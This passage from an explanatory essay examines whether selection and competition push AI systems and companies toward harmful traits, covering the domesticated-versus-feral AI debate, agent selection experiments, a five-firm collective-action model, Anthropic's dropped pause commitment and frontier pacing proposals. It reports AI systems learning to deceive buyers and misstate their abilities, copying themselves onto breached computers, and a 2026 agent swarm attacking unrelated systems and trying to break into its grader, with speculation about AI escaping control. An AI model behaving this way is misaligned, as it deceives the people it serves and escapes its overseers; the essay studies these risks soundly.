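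An AI system might also work out what its developers are selecting for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, because only a system that was already selfish would have a motive to pretend. They add that a Darwinian version would need each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing. But an initial tendency to deceive can come from training on human writing rather than from selection, and selection that removes only the clumsy deceivers would then leave the skilled ones in place.

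### The exchange in *PNAS*

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*. In the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

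The program Tierra is a confined ecosystem in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites have evolved among them without anyone selecting for parasitism. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result on programming problems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry saw such methods as moving toward an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that people still decide which agents have descendants, because people chose the tests.

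He also answers their objections to the comparison with domestic animals. They argue that breeding cattle for milk and corn for size did not make either harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people stay in charge. Boudry replies that chess programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. The example is weak because a chess program can act only on a chessboard, while companies give AI agents access to computers and money.

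The *PNAS* paper also argued that when anyone can download and alter a model, many users with different aims shape what spreads, which looks more like ecology than farming. Some will select for engagement, or for the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that these users are still breeders, however many there are. Medieval farmers developed their crops without any central plan, he notes, and varied tastes produce varied breeds. He compares selection for engagement to the design of addictive cigarettes, where the harm comes from human greed. That may be the right way to assign blame, but evolutionary suicide depends only on whether a trait spreads by giving its bearers a private advantage while ruining something they need. If most users want the same thing, many separate breeders can select for the same trait.

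Boudry condensed his case into a letter to *PNAS*, "Domesticated, not feral". *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) answered that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behavior, and tests of behavior can miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99 percent chance of missing the failure, yet a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures.

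Müller and colleagues also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced these abilities, but argued that they make a shift to the ecosystem scenario possible. Because the worst outcome is the collapse of society, they want regulation before the danger is certain.

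Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that developers may have to judge AI by its outward behavior, as animal breeders always have. He objects to the appeal to precaution because delay can also do harm, as when several countries suspended a COVID vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. He also denies that language models truly deceive. He argues that a moth whose wings mimic something else leaves more offspring if the mimicry works, whereas fooling someone has no effect on a deployed model's future copying.

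That last claim is doubtful. If users prefer a model that flatters them or overstates what it has done, its developer earns more and has a reason to build the next model the same way. The line of models benefits from these traits even though no single running copy does.

The two sides agree that meeting Lewontin's conditions does not by itself make AI selfish, that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, and that nobody should release self-replicating agents. Müller and coauthor Szathmáry want human control over AI reproduction to be centralized and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works. Boudry backs a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he expects that some will get out eventually.

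They differ on how near that is and what would follow. The April paper compared attempts to contain evolving AI with antibiotics, which leave the most resistant bacteria to multiply. Boudry accepts the comparison but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI used against feral AI. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is limited comfort because parasites usually need their hosts, while AI systems might one day not need humans. In Boldin and Kisdi's disease models, the pathogen also destroys its hosts even though it needs them.

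Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but say that regulators can't apply it without measurements. They propose assessing how far the whole system around a model has become able to evolve, as well as testing what the model can do.

### What competition has rewarded so far

Batu El and James Zou tested the effect of competing for approval in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and used other language models to play the customers, voters and readers. They then trained the writing models on the versions the audience preferred. Sales rose by 6.3 percent, while deceptive marketing rose by 14 percent. Votes rose by 4.9 percent, with 22.3 percent more disinformation. Engagement rose by 7.5 percent, with 188.6 percent more disinformation.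 This happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

These are relative increases, so they don't show how common the false statements were. The experiment supports the idea that dishonesty can bring a private advantage when the audience can't check. But the simulated customers couldn't discover that a pitch was false and switch sellers, so the experiment doesn't show how long the advantage would last in a market with repeat customers.

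*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that came closer to natural selection. Each population had 20 agents, all running the same Claude model and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. The agents had to solve problems such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token, or fragment of text, they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

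After 25 rounds, the average results over ten runs of each kind were:

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents knew nothing about the payments and got no feedback, so they could not have planned these results. In the second market, agents that wrote less survived longer. They also made more mistakes because they skipped the intermediate steps, though nobody had selected for wrong answers. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder.

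This is a problem for the claim that domestication gives breeders what they want. People set the rules of both markets, yet one market produced a trait that no buyer of arithmetic would choose. A simple change, charging for errors, raised accuracy to 94 percent. Real customers would quickly notice wrong sums, so the danger is faults they don't notice.

The experiment could not have ended in extinction because the researchers refilled every empty place, keeping the population at 20. In the last round, at 160 tokens per answer, the average agent in the second market was still losing 60 units.

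Selection among AI agents can favor good conduct as well as bad. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents played a game of giving, and the more successful half passed on advice to the next generation. Over ten generations, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, while those built on GPT-4o became less generous. Pilgrim and colleagues also cite Ying and colleagues (2026), whose agents rewrote their own instructions while bidding for contracts. These agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

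All these agents competed in simulations. To learn whether real markets reward cheating, researchers would have to compare commercial models' cheating rates with their sales over several generations of models, controlling for price and ability.

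## Can people, firms and AI agents foresee collective ruin and avoid it?

Bacteria that stop making enzymes cannot know that their population will crash, but some AI systems and the people who run AI companies can foresee a danger. Whether that foresight is enough to stop them depends on who bears the harm.

### Five firms

In an invented example, five firms can each take a risky step, such as releasing a model before testing it fully. The step brings the firm a gain of 3 and does expected harm of 1 to every firm, including itself. Taking the step therefore leaves a firm better off by 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the others do. But if all five take it, each gains 3 and bears 5 in expected harm, so each ends at −2 instead of the 0 it would have had if all had held back. Every director can work this out beforehand, but taking the step is still the best choice for each firm.

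A single owner of all five firms would stop, because each step would bring the owner 3 and cost 5. A binding agreement would also work, for example by fining a firm more than 2 for each step.

If the cost rises to 4, a firm that looks ahead stops on its own, because stepping changes its result by 3 − 4 = −1. Blind selection still favors stepping. Each step harms all the firms equally, so a firm that steps always finishes 3 ahead of one that does not.

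| Harm from each step to every firm | Change in a firm's own result if it steps | Each firm's result if all step | Lead of a firm that steps over one that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | +2 | −2 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | −17 | 3 |

Foresight alone is enough only when stepping harms a firm more than it helps that firm, which here means a cost above 3. When the cost is between 0.6 and 3, each firm gains from its own step, but stepping leaves all of them worse off, so they also need some way to bind one another not to step.

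Even at a cost of 4, restraint may not last. If one firm underestimates the harm and takes the step, it ends at −1 and the others at −4, counting expected harm. But that harm doesn't appear in anyone's accounts until the disaster happens, so investors see only that one firm has earned 3 more than its rivals. If capital, staff and customers move to that firm, the cautious firms shrink or close, and new ones copy the leader. Once all five firms take the step, each ends at −17. Aggressive individuals spread in the same way in the earlier population model. The managers' foresight can't prevent this unless investors, staff and customers share it or a rule binds every firm.

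The calculation changes if the harm does not grow with each additional step. Suppose the first step by any firm causes every firm an expected harm of 4, and further steps make things no worse. Hendrycks's imagined war has this form, since the risk of losing control is the same whether one side or both go ahead. A firm that expects the others to hold back will hold back too, because stepping would leave it at −1. If it expects another firm to step, it will treat the harm as already done and step as well, to gain 3. The firms will therefore hold back without a fine if they have good reason to believe that nobody else will step.

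### Aviation and nuclear power

Some dangerous technologies have become safer under competition. Boudry and Friederich give the example of flying, which they say became safer because of advances in physics and engineering, national and international regulation, and passengers who care about safety above all. Carelessness can ruin an airline. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the company, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Early critics of nuclear power predicted that rival operators would cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly. Nuclear power is now one of the safest energy sources in deaths per unit of energy, even counting the accidents.

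In terms of the five-firm example, passengers, courts and regulators raised a careless company's own costs until carelessness became unprofitable. AI companies are in a similar position when their customers can see the fault. A coding agent that deletes a client's files will cost its maker sales. But if a model helps a stranger build a weapon, or escapes human control, much of the harm falls on people who never bought anything from the company. Liability also deters less when the damage could exceed the company's assets.

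Boudry and Friederich name two other differences. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, some of which nobody has thought of. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich compare AI developers to plant breeders before modern genetics, who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. They conclude that both differences make regulation harder but that neither would make AI systems selfish. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't address the problem of the five firms, which can ruin one another without any selfish AI.

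Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed regulating AI more like aviation. According to a summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), the plan would require outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block unsafe releases, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. The obstacle is the slowness of political institutions, which Amodei compares in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

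### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic had already tried to restrain itself without a law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. An escape clause at first covered only extreme emergencies, but a later version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of the capability levels without equivalent safeguards.

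On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. In the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company blames a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would lead the field and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

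Anthropic (2026) also admitted when announcing the change that the thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models became available before longer studies could finish. Without clear evidence, Anthropic had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, and American politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards were also impossible for any single company to achieve alone. The think tank RAND had described its standard for protecting models against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

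Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. In place of the pause commitment, it promised regular risk reports, a public list of nonbinding safety goals, and stronger measures where it can be confident that other developers are taking them too. The last promise fits the case where a firm will hold back if it trusts the others to do the same.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, accept that the collective action problem is real. They also think the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger a costly pause. But they say an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have moved others to act. A report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment, they say, will not have the same effect. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse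 to weaken their policies, and they argue that a company held back by its rivals should press harder for regulation. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. This loss of trust makes restraint less likely if companies will hold back only when they believe their rivals will too.

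In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, made a broader attack on Anthropic in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The piece promoted *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They add that the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center cited the dropped pause commitments and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The center also objected that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage.

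The critics have a strong point about Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic keeps developing AI because it believes its rivals would do so without it, but those rivals can give the same reason, and Anthropic is one of the competitors they have in mind. Each company can be right about the others and still help cause the race they all fear.

The day after the statement appeared, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Investors did buy shares in a company that had given up its pause commitment, but this doesn't show that they rewarded the decision, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have raised if it had kept the commitment.

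### Attempts to slow down together

By then Amodei (2026) was calling for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

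Amodei proposed three steps. First, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some such agreements raise legal problems. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic can take only the first step alone, and that step makes restraint easier to check but doesn't require it.

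In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He also points out that Amodei made the call while Anthropic was winning. In the five-firm example, directors lose nothing by praising restraint, so the test of their commitment is whether they accept a rule that could cost them money.

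Competition also makes the checking harder. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. It has proposed some public measurements instead. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

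An agreement to slow AI development needs a measure on which to set a limit. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's figures. But he thinks a limit based on loss alone has drawbacks that a complete system would have to address.

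One problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

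Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine that last problem in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Unused discoveries would pile up, and a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. Companies could also cheat on the measure. A model that never writes the letter Z could be very capable, yet its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to words containing that letter. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and his coauthors still favor the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, and would like it to cover research on better training methods too.

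### AI agents sharing a resource

AI agents increasingly make decisions alongside other agents, so their foresight matters too. Piatti and colleagues tested it in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one of their simulations, five agents, all run by the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch. The agents then learn what the others took and discuss it, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

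If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills, so they can keep doing this indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 remain. These grow to 50, which is too little for every agent to take 15 again, and trying to would empty the lake. Over a year, each agent gets 120 tons if they all keep to 10 at a time, compared with about 25 if they all try to take 15.

Most models of the time emptied the lake or nearly did. Even the best one kept the resource going for the full twelve months in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Piatti and colleagues traced most failures to agents being unable to work out how each agent's actions would affect the group in the long term. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

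Two studies from 2025 suggest that better reasoning would not solve the problem. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave models 100 points each, which they could keep or put into a common pool. The researchers doubled the pool and shared it equally. In a group of four, a player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50 of them, but the group gains 100. GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, contributed only 20 percent of the time. Adding five or six steps of reasoning to GPT-4o cut its contributions nearly in half.

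The two sets of results are compatible. Overfishing soon hurts the agents that do it, so an agent that thinks ahead has a selfish reason to stop, as does the firm facing a cost of 4. In the game with the pool, a player does better by keeping the points, just as the firm facing a cost of 1 does better by stepping. A model that reasons longer is more likely to notice this.

In the other study, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between a group whose members could punish one another and a group without punishment. Reasoning models such as o1 had serious trouble cooperating, while some ordinary models cooperated consistently. This is a worse sign, because the reasoning models had a way to enforce cooperation and still failed. All of these models are now old, however, and training may have changed how their successors behave.

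### Whom the foresight serves

Agents that cooperate well can also be dangerous. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI model host Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked computer systems unrelated to their task without being asked to and tried to break into the program that graded them. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

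Such a swarm behaves like the single owner of the five firms. It would refuse a step that gives one member 3 but takes 1 from each of the five. If the step instead took nothing from the members and 100 from people outside the swarm, the swarm would go ahead, and better coordination would only help it do so.

Boudry and Friederich suggest that AI systems outside human control might plan their own evolution by explicit criteria rather than leave it to blind selection. That could save them from evolutionary suicide, but whether it also protected people would depend on the criteria. If Hendrycks is right that people will have little to offer such systems in return, the systems could avoid their own collective ruin without considering human welfare.
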